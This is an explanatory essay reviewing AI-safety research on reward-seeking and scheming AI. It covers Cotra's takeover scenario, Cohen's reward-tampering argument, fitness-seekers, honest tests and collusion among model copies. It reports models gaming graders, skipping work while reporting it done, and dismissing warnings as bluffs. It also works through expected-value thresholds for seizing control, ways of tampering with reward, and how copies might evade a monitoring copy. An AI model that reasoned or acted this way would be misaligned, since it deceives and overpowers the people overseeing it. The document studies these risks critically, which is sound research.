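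Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour to gain power, divides the process further. Something collects information about the system's behaviour, a person or a model evaluates it, a computer stores the result, and the algorithm uses that result to change the weights. Carlsmith usually treats these parts together because they agree closely in training, but he warns that systems aiming at different parts might behave very differently outside training.

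Even the recorded reward may exist in more than one place. Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish the reward written in a log file from the reward used in training. The two normally match, so a system that aimed to maximise the logged reward would usually do well in training by passing the tests. But if it edited only the log, it would achieve its aim and training would not strengthen the system for doing so.

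The standard of judgement can change too. Carlsmith imagines a system that learned in 2023 to seek whatever the 2023 evaluators would approve of. If the evaluators change their standards in 2024 and training continues, the system will lose reward whenever the old and new standards conflict. Carlsmith therefore thinks training is more likely to produce a system that aims to satisfy whatever evaluation process is in use at the time. Such a system could have a reason to influence that process.

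### From an action to influence in deployment

Mallen and Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trace how an action in training affects which motives survive. They use the term "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside a system that influences its actions, such as one that makes a robot reach for nearby litter. They define a motive as a cognitive pattern that steers the system towards whatever actions the pattern predicts will lead to a particular result.

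Their chain begins with an action, such as writing a piece of code. The code passes some tests and gets a score from a reward model, which together determine the reward for the episode. The reward leads the training algorithm to strengthen the patterns that favoured the action, and these patterns influence what the system does in deployment. That influence may bring long-term power, which would help with almost any distant goal, such as making many paperclips.

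Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern fit if the actions it favours cause it to gain influence in this way. A system could pursue something at almost any point along the chain and still be fit. Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) uses the term "fitness-seekers" for systems that aim to be selected, or aim for something that closely leads to selection. The table shows three kinds of fitness-seeker and the two main alternatives to them.

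| Motive | What the system is after | Where this lies in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle of habits | Many separate things, such as passing tests and sounding confident | Mostly before the reward |
| Reward on the episode | A high score for all the actions that share one reward | At the reward |
| Return on the action | Strong reinforcement of the action it is taking now | Between the reward and the strengthening of patterns |
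| Influence through deployment | Having a say in what the deployed system does | At the influence itself |
| Scheming | A later goal that influence would help with | After the influence |

Reward on the episode and return on the action are the hardest to tell apart. If a chatbot gets one undiscounted score at the end, every action has the same return, and the two motives lead to the same behaviour. But suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 now or 1.5 ten steps later, and the return discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The later reward then adds only about 0.52 to the current action's return. A system that aims for the highest return on its current action takes the 1, while a system that aims for the highest total reward on the episode waits for the 1.5. Mallen also notes that common algorithms limit how much any single action can change the weights, which may give actions in the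 same episode slightly different incentives.

An episode may also be shorter than a conversation. Mallen gives the example of a model that does some work and then has to confess any cheating. If the confession gets its own reward, it counts as a separate episode. A system that seeks reward on the episode could then cheat in the work and honestly confess it afterwards.

In a made-up coding task, a model earns one point for each of ten tests it passes and up to 5 points from a reward model for its explanation. One of the tests expects a wrong answer by mistake. A model that aims to do what the user meant writes correct code, fails that test and explains why. It gets 9 points for the tests and 4 for its slightly awkward explanation, a total of 13. A model that aims for reward adds a special case to pass the mistaken test, writes a confident explanation and gets 15.

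A model whose goal is influence does the same, because training would weaken it if it scored low. A schemer also does this, because it aims to reach deployment with its goal intact. A model with two habits, making failed tests pass and sounding confident, also gets 15 without representing reward. All of these models submit the same text, so the score can't be used to tell them apart, though it is higher than the score of the model that did what the user meant.

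Cotra's Alex could behave this way even if it wanted to help people. Cotra argues that such an Alex would lose reward whenever it was too honest, so training would keep pushing it away from its benevolent aims unless it pursued reward as ruthlessly as any other system. Its behaviour in the laboratory would then be no evidence of whether it was benevolent. This argument requires training to be thorough enough to punish small losses of reward, and Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that it usually is. They note that many current models probably finish training without discovering some of the ways of cheating that would have earned reward.

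In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen stresses that people often see a model cheat without asking what motivated it, although different motives could lead to very different behaviour in deployment. He also says the chain leaves out two influences on motives that may matter more than anything in it. Advanced systems may reflect on their own aims, and they may develop something like a culture as copies communicate and remember.

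### Wanting reward for itself or for something else

Carlsmith uses the term "training-gaming" for a system that understands how it is being trained and deliberately tries to do well on some part of the reward process. Doing well may be a terminal goal, which the system wants for its own sake, like an employee who loves getting good performance reviews. Or it may be an instrumental goal, which the system wants as a means to something else, like an employee who wants good reviews in order to get a raise.

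A system may want reward as a means to an innocent end. Carlsmith suggests, for instance, that it might want its designers to get raises. He uses the word "schemer" only for a system that games its training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

Many successful systems would not be gaming their training. If developers reward an agent for collecting gold coins, it may learn to pursue the coins, or anything made of gold. In either case it would not consider the reward process, much as a good engineer can concentrate on building widgets without thinking about performance reviews.

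It also matters whether a system wants reward only for the current episode or over its whole existence. Nothing that happens after an episode ends affects its score, so training does not directly penalise a system for ignoring what comes later. A system that wanted as much reward as possible over its whole existence would therefore want something that training never directly pushed it to want. If it then gamed its training to gain power over its future rewards, Carlsmith would call it a schemer, even though it wanted only reward. He thought Cotra's essay was not clear enough about this distinction.

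### Is reward a simple thing to want?

Since many motives can earn the same score, the motive a network ends up with depends partly on which is easiest to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a single aim such as scoring well has an advantage because it is useful in every task, so every task can strengthen it, whereas a habit such as sounding confident is useful only in some. When training introduces an unfamiliar kind of task, a system that aims to score well can work out what to do, while one that relies on habits may not have a suitable one. They compare this to the way language models learn general patterns of text rather than just memorising passages.

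Carlsmith adds that developers can detect and remove a motive when they can easily find situations where acting on it earns less reward. If they suspect that curiosity drives a model, they can give it tasks where following its curiosity lowers its reward, and training will weaken the curiosity. They cannot weaken a desire for reward in the same way, because acting on that desire earns reward.

Reward-seeking may also be simpler than scheming. A schemer has to work out that scoring well will help with its real goal, and keep checking whether something else would help more. Mallen suggests that if these extra steps never change what the system does in training, they may disappear, leaving a system that pursues a high score for its own sake.

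On the other hand, a huge number of long-term goals could lead to scheming, so training might be more likely to produce one of them. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but warns against relying on the count. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 updates that each ruled out half of the remaining possibilities could overcome the difference. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level, and has been trained by ordinary methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

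The argument from simplicity is less convincing when the alternative is a bundle of habits. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that if developers use only a handful of scoring methods, one habit per method might earn almost all the available reward. Habits also take less computation than working out from scratch what a grader wants.

Critics of the argument object that reward is not a natural concept outside training. The system observes text, images and test results, but not the number used to update it, just as people know their children but did not evolve to know about their genes. In ordinary use there may be no such number. A system that wanted reward might then have nothing to pursue, or might have the odd goal of getting its conversations chosen for training.

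Training on real conversations would tend to discourage that aim. Suppose a company trains on 1% of them, and good work scores 10. Saying something alarming would raise a conversation's chance of selection to 50%, but the conversation would score only 2. A system that maximised expected reward would say the alarming thing, because its expected reward would be 1 (50% of 2) rather than 0.1 (1% of 10). But if other conversations in training typically score well above 2, the algorithm will make the alarming remark less likely because it scores below average.

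Carlsmith, citing a discussion of this point between Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, therefore thinks training may favour a system that aims for whatever would score well if the current conversation were selected for scoring. A system can have that aim in every conversation, whether or not anyone scores it. This account works well where developers keep training on live use, as Cursor does. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that it is unclear what seeking reward would mean for a model whose weights are frozen and that knows nobody will score it, though they think such a model would probably allow for the possibility that it was still in training.

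Language models' training text also includes a great deal about rewards, graders and tests, so the concept of reward should not be hard for them to learn. But in their work they encounter instructions, test results and people's reactions. Simplicity is therefore a better reason to expect a loose aim, such as doing well according to whoever or whatever judges the work, than an attachment to a particular number on a server.

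Because the aim is so loose, it matters whose judgement the system follows when its judges disagree. OpenAI tests this by training models on invented documents in which the grader rewards one style of code while the user or the company's leadership prefers another.

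## How would each kind of reward maximiser behave outside its training conditions?

An early demonstration that two goals can earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards used a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to play the game, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

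The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level. "Get the coin" and "run right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to run right. In the maze experiment that Cotra cited, which comes from the same paper, the agent followed colour rather than shape 89% of the time.

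An average score can hide this kind of failure, because an agent that just heads right will often run into a randomly placed coin. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

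More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when 2% of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Developers can use this method when they know which two goals they need to separate, but as Carlsmith pointed out, it doesn't work if one of the goals is reward itself.

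In another of Langosco's games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. These agents were small networks that had no information about their training. The experiments show that training can leave a system's goal undetermined, but they don't show which goal a language model would learn.

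### A coding agent with six possible motives

Suppose a company trains an agent to fix bugs in billing software, and the reward for each fix is its test score plus a reviewer's rating. The agent earns high reward. It may want the bugs fixed, or it may have habits such as making failing tests pass. It may seek reward on the episode, people's good opinion or continued deployment, or it may be a schemer. If the tests and reviewers were rarely wrong, the agent's record would fit all six explanations.

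The company then puts the agent in charge of billing for an online shop. The agent discovers that the system has been overcharging 2,000 customers by a few pence, which nobody has noticed. The table gives predictions for two situations. In one, training continues but nobody reads the code any more. The reward depends only on how few customers complain, so telling customers about the overcharge would lower it. In the other, the company has frozen the agent's weights and nobody scores anything.

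| What the agent is after | Reward depends only on complaints | No reward at all |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the task done | Corrects the overcharge and tells customers, though complaints rise | Does the same |
| Habits, such as turning tests green | Ignores the overcharge if no test fails, until training creates new habits | Keeps its old habits |
| Reward on the episode | Tells nobody, and may make the complaint form harder to find | Unclear: may act as though in training, fall back on habits or adopt another aim |
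| People's good opinion | Owns up only if it expects honesty to impress people more than the mistake annoys them | Does the same, because people still form opinions |
| Staying deployed | Keeps complaints low, but avoids tricks that would get it replaced if anyone found out | Keeps looking useful and safe to whoever could replace it |
| Scheming | Keeps complaints low while looking for lasting power | Looks for lasting power, with less need to keep up a score |

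These predictions assume that each agent has one motive and understands the consequences of its actions, but real systems will probably have mixed motives. The first situation is also unstable, because continued training on complaints would gradually teach even a well-meaning agent to keep quiet, as Cotra argued about Alex.

Mallen and Shlegeris think that simple aims such as "the code passes its tests" will probably carry over to deployment straightforwardly. But they say that the behaviour of a bundle of habits depends heavily on which habits it contains. Some bundles would produce much the same behaviour as in training, while others might motivate a takeover attempt. Schemers are more predictable because they will seek power, though a schemer may mistake a trap for a real opportunity and get caught. In a comment on their essay, Mallen says that a fitness-seeker would more likely than not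 behave in deployment much as it did in training.

### When there is no reward to seek

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that even with a perfect grader, a reward-seeker could go wrong where grading is absent or no longer influences it.

In his Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers, Mallen calls a reward maximiser's behaviour outside its training conditions a "genuine ambiguity", unless developers keep training the system while it is in use, which he considers quite plausible. If they don't, he sees several ways the system could behave.

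It might act as though it were still in training, however strong the evidence against this. The billing agent would then imagine the most likely way someone could be scoring it, based on its past training. It might report the overcharge because reviewers used to reward candour. Mallen expects this because a system that stops doing this whenever it thinks training is over will sometimes be wrong and lose reward.

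Suppose an agent values the extra reward for careful work ten times as much as the effort it would save by working carelessly. If it multiplies the value of reward by the probability that it is in training, it will work carefully only when that probability is above 10%. An agent that always acts as though it is in training will work carefully however unlikely that is.

If some training tasks look so much like live use that the probability-weighing agent puts its chance of being in training at 5%, it will get careless and lose reward. Training will then favour the agent that always assumes it is in training. But if no training task looks that convincing, both agents will earn the same reward and training will not favour either, just as it does not favour an agent that seeks the coin over one that seeks the right-hand wall. Mallen accepts that the pressure may be weak for this reason.

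Alternatively, a system that thinks nobody is scoring it might fall back on its other motives. This could improve its behaviour. If the billing agent also cares a little about customers, it may tell them about the overcharge once keeping complaints low no longer earns it reward. Mallen suggests that a slightly virtuous system might do better safety research in this situation than a pure reward-seeker. But a system whose other motives include laziness or a desire for power would behave worse, and developers may know little about those motives if reward-seeking drove most of the behaviour they saw in training.

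Similar problems could arise if a system merely believes that nobody is watching. In their essay for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that handles sensitive data and concludes that its actions are less likely to be logged. If its good behaviour depended on monitoring, it might misbehave even if monitoring was still running. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, adds that a model might sort situations by what their graders seem to check. Training it to be honest in one sort of situation would then do little to make it honest in another.

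Mallen's most troubling possibility is that the system reflects on what it wants and adopts another aim. Wanting a high reward worked well throughout training. But a capable system might later find that its own work has transformed its surroundings and that its developers no longer train it. It might also realise that its choice of aim will largely determine what happens next. Mallen thinks such a system could well settle on long-term goals, because wanting reward now gives it little reason to make sure it still wants reward later. He adds that "reward" is a poor guide to many questions a powerful system might face, such as what to do with complete control of its own reward process.

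Mallen concedes that the outcome is "quite unclear, possibly including to the AI". These are arguments about incentives, and he leaves to future research how models trained to seek fitness respond to strong evidence that they are not in training. Current systems seem more likely to act as though in training or fall back on habits than to adopt a new aim. In his later clarification, Mallen notes that current systems tend to lose coherence over very long stretches of text, which leaves them little room for sustained reflection.

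### Work that is good only where someone can check it

Crude rewards cause a subtler problem when an agent does research or gives advice. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen argues that a fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that someone might check. He calls the result "Potemkin work", after the villages that supposedly had showy fronts and nothing behind them. For example, if a shop asks the billing agent whether its payment system is secure, the agent may run every scan the owner has heard of and write a polished report, but never examine the one unusual component that no scan covers.

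Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward maximiser to a hungry dog. Hunger makes a dog more obedient while it thinks obeying the trainer is the best way to get food, but much less obedient if the trainer can't see it or someone has spilled a bag of food nearby.

Mallen thinks this would harm AI safety research more than capability research. People who want a more capable model can run experiments to see whether its scores on realistic tests go up. A plan for keeping a future model under control is much harder to check, so a company could make rapid progress on capability while its safety work only looked good. He adds that poor work might also slow capability research. That could help overall if people used the extra time to do the safety work themselves, and if the general decline in the quality of information didn't outweigh the benefit.

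Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers some evidence of this kind of work already. In it, Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult tasks. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. On large tasks, it tended to leave out parts that were harder and where it was less obvious whether the work had been done. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically replied straight away that it hadn't. Separate AI reviewers sometimes missed cheating because the write-up was convincing.

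This is mostly one person's experience, and Greenblatt says his way of using the models probably makes the problem more common. He suspects that most of the behaviour comes from habits the models learned through poor grading on tasks that are hard to check, and he doesn't think they have a coherent goal of fooling people. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but that it would very likely persist where even experts often disagree about the right answer.

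Mallen also acknowledges other explanations for poor work on such tasks. A model may not have had enough useful feedback to learn to do them well, or it may not be trying. One way to look for the difference would be to tell the model truthfully how its work will be scored. A fitness-seeker that believes the description should quickly improve on whatever the new score covers, whereas a model that lacks the skill should improve much less.

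### Motives that change during deployment

Tests before release can also become out of date because a system's motives can change while it works. Mallen is particularly worried that one copy of a system might adopt an ambitious goal and pass it on to others. This could happen by chance, because someone gave the copy an especially ambitious task, or because the copy hid a mistake and then had to hide the cover-up, leaving it with more and more to lose from being discovered. A copy that can find no reward to seek might also start to reflect and arrive at such a goal.

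The goal only has to arise once. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of adopting it during a month's work, the probability that at least one of a million copies does so that month is about 63%. A developer who tested 1,000 copies for a month before release would have only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing it happen.

A goal could spread between copies through shared memory files, chat channels or common code, or through further training on the copies' work. Mallen gives a mild example from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler". He attributes this to an accidental trait that spread from one exchange to another. Long-term goals may have an advantage in spreading, because a copy with a long-term goal benefits from recruiting others, while a copy that wants a high score on its current task usually does not.

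This argument is more speculative than the argument about work that only looks good, because a copy that develops a goal would still have to persuade other copies and avoid being noticed. Mallen calls this scenario currently the most plausible way for AI used inside a company to cause a catastrophic loss of control, but only "among implausible options".

Continued training would limit drift, because a copy whose behaviour drifted too far would lose reward. A reward-seeker would also have a clear reward to seek and less reason to reflect. However, Mallen thinks that if the reward measured how much each action contributed to the success of the whole deployment, the system might come to treat the deployment as one long episode. Copies that had cared only about their own tasks would then have a reason to work together, including against their overseers.

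### Honest tests

Researchers could learn more about a system's motive by offering it real control over its reward. In the honest test Redwood Research describes, developers put the system in an isolated environment and truthfully tell it that it can control its own weights and training there. They then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum or does something else undesirable. The system probably understands that either action may lead the developers not to deploy it.

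Suppose the company offers this to a copy of the billing agent while it is fixing a bug. If the agent seeks reward on the episode, it should take the maximum reward, because it doesn't care what happens afterwards. An agent that wants to stay deployed and a schemer should both refuse, because they would lose by revealing themselves. An agent that wants the bug fixed has no use for the reward. An agent that seeks people's good opinion will probably refuse if it expects the staff to disapprove, while one with a bundle of habits may carry on as usual unless something in the test triggers a habit.

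Taking the reward is therefore good evidence of a problem, but refusing it is only weak evidence that there is none. The test also separates high reward from the survival of the system's current tendencies, much as the researchers separated two things that normally went together in training when they moved the coin. In training, a high reward had always helped those tendencies survive, but now it threatens them. Mallen notes that a system that had always pursued reward might naturally respond by protecting itself, in which case it would act like a system that seeks influence.

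All of this assumes the system believes the offer. Suppose taking it brings a reward of 1 if the offer is genuine and 0 if it is a trap, while ordinary work brings 0.8. A reward-seeker should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 80% likely to be genuine. If it thinks the likelihood is 70%, it will do the ordinary work and look just like an agent that wants the bug fixed.

An AI system has good reasons to doubt what developers tell it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and that developers control much of what these systems see and believe. Mallen suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the system to believe them, but warns that both approaches may fail.

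Mallen tried a small version of such an offer on Claude Opus 4.6, with donations to charity as the reward, and gave the model a draft of his essay to explain why. In one of two attempts, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation, plus $5 for completing the task, and Mallen paid the $55. In the other, it declined to choose. The model generally denied having preferences of its own, and a summary of its reasoning included a denial that it was a reward-seeker. This denial could be true, or the model may have inferred from the essay that reward-seeking was unwelcome.

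A system can also look bolder than it is because it doesn't believe a warning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test of versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training. The prompt contained an instruction and a conflicting hint that the grader would reward an odd number. A late version sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that a person would then read its reasoning. In these cases, it often reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

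In the discussion below that post, one reader argued that this worked as an honest test, because a schemer or a system that wanted to stay deployed would avoid such an obvious hack. A researcher involved in the work disagreed, saying that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the hack was intended. A schemer might also correctly judge that cheating on a toy problem would not lead to serious retraining. That seems right, since an honest test can separate reward-seekers from schemers only if a schemer would lose something it cares about by accepting the offer.

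In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models whose own grades determined their reward during training reached a reward near 1.0 with an accuracy of only about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when someone else did the grading. This shows that training reinforces inflated grades when they increase reward. An honest test is a different kind of experiment, meant to find out what a system chooses once it has its motives.

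Developers can also spoil an honest test by acting on its results. Suppose 100 training runs produce 40 systems that want the task done, 40 reward-seekers that believe the offer, 10 reward-seekers that don't, and 10 schemers. The test catches only the 40 reward-seekers that believe the offer. If the developers discard them, 60 systems remain, including 20 reward-seekers and schemers that the test can't detect. If the developers instead retrain the 40 until they refuse the offer, perhaps 10 will come to want the task done while the other 30 just learn to distrust such offers. All 100 systems will then pass, but half will still be reward-seekers or schemers.

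## Would a reward maximiser try to take control of its own reward?

A reward-seeker that slips through such tests and goes into use still depends on people for its reward. Cotra argued in 2022 that a capable enough system would eventually try to end this dependence by force. Her argument about Alex, the imaginary research system, has four premises:

1. In deployment, Alex keeps choosing the actions it expects to bring the most reward.
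2. As long as people decide the reward, Alex can't count on getting all of it.
3. If Alex controlled the process that produces the reward, it could give itself the maximum from then on.
4. An attempt to take control becomes more likely to succeed as Alex becomes more capable and people understand less of what it does.

She concludes that at some point an attempt has a higher expected reward than continuing to work for people, so Alex makes the attempt.

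The second premise can hold even if people are generous, because training works only if better work gets more reward than worse work, so some work must get less than the maximum. People also enter low scores by mistake. As for the fourth premise, Cotra imagines that by this stage Alex has written almost all of the data centre's code and designed almost all of its hardware, while people judge its work by profits and general impressions.

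Alex's actions would depend on what it takes "reward" to mean. If it wants a high number in the company's records, it could seize the data centre, change the number and stop people from changing it back. If it wants certain people to enter a high number, it could take them hostage. If it wants people to believe that it is doing well, it could show them invented logs or alter their judgement with drugs. Cotra expects control to serve most of these aims better in the end, though some would be harder to satisfy than others. One exception would be wanting the approval of people who know exactly what Alex has done, since few of them would approve of a takeover.

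### Why better generalisation would not help

The maze agent that chased yellow objects had learned the wrong rule, but Cotra stresses that Alex would be generalising well, because even in a new setting it would still be doing what training had rewarded. Larger models with more varied training usually generalise better. That helps with faults such as racist remarks, because a better model learns more quickly what people want and applies it elsewhere. But a takeover would rely on the same skill of working out what brings the most reward, so she expected this risk to grow as models improved.

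Tests may not show whether a model would try to take control of its reward. Developers can't safely give it a real chance to take over, and a capable model might recognise a staged one. It could wait to act until it saw evidence that nobody would pay to produce just to fool it. Christiano's example was the factorisation of an extremely large number.

In the *Appendices*, Cotra describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers might show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. If they could repeatedly predict such failures in different fields, she would have more reason to think training might also fail to produce a system that pursues reward.

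### When an attempt would pay

Under the fourth premise, the chance of success rises, but it may never rise high enough to make an attempt worthwhile. How high it has to be depends on what Alex would give up by trying. In a made-up example, cooperation brings an average reward of 0.8 per step, successful control brings 1, and a failed attempt brings nothing afterwards because people switch Alex off. An attempt that takes no time then has a higher expected reward than cooperation only if its chance of success is above 80%.

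Now let the episode last T steps, let the attempt use up k of them without reward, and let cooperation bring c per step. With a chance of success p, the attempt pays only if

p × (T − k) > c × T, which means p > cT/(T − k).

| Reward per step for cooperating | Length of the episode | Steps the attempt uses up | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Any | 0 | Above 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 50 | None is enough: success brings 50 in total and cooperation 80 |
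| 0.8 | 10,000 | 50 | Above about 0.804 |
| 0.99 | Any | 0 | Above 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 50 | Above about 0.995 |

Even an attempt that is certain to succeed earns more reward than cooperating only if the episode is longer than k/(1 − c) steps, where k is the number of steps lost to the attempt and c is the reward per step for cooperating. If k is 50, the episode must be longer than 250 steps when c is 0.8 and longer than 5,000 when c is 0.99. Short episodes and high rewards for cooperating therefore strengthen each other's effect in discouraging an attempt.

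These numbers depend on reward having a ceiling. If Alex could write in any number and were trying to maximise it, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion per step would give a far higher expected reward than a safe 0.8. Mallen, of Redwood Research, argues that training might not produce a system that takes such gambles, because common algorithms limit each update, usually to a change of around 20% in an action's probability. Beyond some point, a higher return brings no extra reinforcement, so the system may learn to give little weight to returns above that point.

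### Why punishing failed attempts may select for patience

The penalty for failure might be much milder than being switched off. Suppose that people undo a clumsy attempt and put Alex back to work at an average reward of 0.7 per step. If the attempt takes no time, it now raises Alex's expected reward whenever its chance of success is above one in three, since (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) is about 0.33. If Alex tries as soon as the odds are good enough, it will fail about two times in three, and people will get plenty of warning.

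Punishing failed attempts severely would deter some of them. If failure brings an average reward of −9 per step, an attempt has a higher expected reward than continuing to work only when its chance of success is above 98%, so an Alex with a 90% chance now keeps working. But when Alex does try, it fails only about one time in 50, so people will probably see no failed attempt before one succeeds.

Cotra expects training to push Alex towards a takeover even if Alex never calculates that it would bring more reward. When people catch and penalise an attempt, training weakens the tendencies that led to it and favours ones that avoid anything people could later discover and punish. Penalties can't discourage a quick and decisive takeover in the same way, because people would no longer control the reward afterwards.

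Small successes could also strengthen the habit of tampering before anyone notices. In the *Appendices*, Cotra imagines Alex editing the evaluators' website so that a click on "thumbs down" records a "thumbs up". The next update would reinforce whatever led Alex to do this, and a later penalty might not fully reverse it. She considers this scenario more speculative than flattery or slanted evidence, partly because Alex would know that people regard hacking as much worse.

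### A similar conclusion from explicit assumptions

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reached a similar conclusion by analysing an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They found that such an agent can never rule out that its goal is the reward signal itself, rather than what the signal was meant to report.

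In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Michael Cohen uses an imaginary box to explain why an agent might take control of its reward. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the paper, so its reward is what the camera sees. The agent then gets the most reward by keeping a 1 in front of the camera and making sure that nobody can ever take it away.

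The argument depends on six assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and it must weigh the benefits of testing them against the drawbacks. It must not dismiss the camera explanation from the start, and the drawbacks of testing it must be small. An agent with enough ways to act must be able to take control of its reward, and the agent must be able to beat the people who try to stop it.

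Cotra leaves open what Alex would think its reward is, whereas Cohen gives a reason for it to decide on something close to the recorded number. He also explains why the agent would want so much power. If it plans over a million years, it gains by cutting its risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, for instance by building a defence against comets.

Some systems don't meet the assumptions. For a program that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory than one involving planet Earth and a computer. An agent that maximises only its next five rewards may skip the test with the paper because it would lose too much reward. An agent that has stopped learning can't use the test's result. Cohen thinks developers will usually want systems that plan far ahead and keep learning.

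In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen used deliberately generous estimates and put the chance of surviving such systems at no more than 61%. Of that, 48 percentage points came from the chance that governments or other groups would stop people from building them. He gave only a 10% chance that every such system built by developers who weren't trying to avoid the danger would violate at least one of the argument's assumptions. These figures are one researcher's judgements, but they show that he placed more hope in prevention than in the argument being wrong.

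### Would the system be after reward?

Turner disputes the first premise, that Alex keeps choosing whatever brings the most reward, by arguing that reward is not what a trained system pursues. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few tries to find out what raises the score and the rest to do it. Cohen thinks this is deliberate pursuit of reward, and that an agent that has learned to do this in new games would find it useful elsewhere too.

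The example shows that a versatile agent needs to learn from feedback, but the agent could use that feedback as evidence about something other than reward. A programmer runs tests to find out whether her code works. If someone replaced them with tests that always pass, she would lose that information and be no closer to working code. Cohen's argument is strong for an agent whose reward defines its goal, but much weaker for one that already has a goal and treats reward as evidence about how to reach it.

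Cotra has a different reply. She argues that most other motives would also lead an AI to try to take control. If Alex has a mixture of strange desires, she says, the company is like people trying to control an advanced alien species through rewards and punishments. Whatever the aliens want, they would probably get more of it if nobody could retrain or delete them. This argument is convincing if the AI has ambitious, long-term goals. But an agent that only wants to fix the bug in front of it, or has a habit of making tests pass, has little reason to take control of a data centre.

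Benevolent motives would also make the first premise false if they survived training. Cotra accepts that Alex is more likely to end up wanting to help people than to want something arbitrary such as paperclips, because helpfulness earned reward early on, before Alex understood its situation. But so did other drives, such as working quickly or understanding how things work. She sees no reason to expect training to make helpfulness, rather than one of these other drives, Alex's main ambition.

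A moral rule could stop Alex even if it had other ambitions, just as many ambitious people refuse to steal. Cotra replies that a group that doesn't share their values would control Alex's copies almost completely, and that people in that position wouldn't have to be psychopaths to rebel. She thinks a rule strict enough to keep Alex obedient would be more like Stockholm syndrome than ordinary decency. But the comparison assumes that human control harms Alex's interests, which is part of what the argument has to establish.

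Even a moderate scruple could keep Alex from trying to take control. If Alex subtracted 0.3 per step for the harm of a takeover, it would value control at 0.7 and cooperation at 0.8, so it would not try even if success were certain. But Cotra expects training to wear down any scruple that reduces Alex's reward.

### Are episodes long enough, and would copies cooperate?

The third premise is that control would bring the maximum reward from then on, which matters to Alex only if Alex cares about later reward. In a Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers, Mallen considers a system that gets its reward after building a single training environment. Such a system would be unlikely to disempower anyone before then. A system that regarded its whole deployment as one episode would have much more time to do so.

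Developers could therefore hand out smaller jobs. In his essay on the risks from such systems, Mallen contrasts "advance the frontier of AI capabilities" with making one part of training more efficient on a small budget. Dividing the work this way would reduce efficiency, as bureaucracy does in human organisations, so companies may not do it until they have seen serious misbehaviour.

Short episodes give less protection if many copies work together. Suppose a takeover needs 50,000 steps of work and each copy's episode lasts 1,000. One copy could never finish, but 1,000 copies would need to give up only 50 steps each. If each copy would get full reward after success, the attempt would raise its expected reward as long as the chance of success was above about 84%.

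The objection that copies wouldn't cooperate applies to the fourth premise, because without cooperation the chance of success might stay low. A copy that seeks reward only on its own episode doesn't care how the others do. It would prefer to let them take the risk, and the copies in control at the end would have no selfish reason to reward those that had helped. Mallen thinks these obstacles are fragile, because rewarding the helpers would require almost nothing. A slight concern for other copies, or a habit of accepting deals that help everyone, might be enough to overcome them.

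Developers could exploit the same selfishness by having one copy monitor another. Mallen suggests that Cotra's story might have gone differently if the company had done this. Suppose an honest report brings the monitor a reward of 0.95, and staying quiet brings 1 if the takeover succeeds and 0 if it fails. The monitor should then stay quiet only if it thinks success is more than 95% likely. But if people couldn't recognise the attack even after careful inspection, a report might earn no reward.

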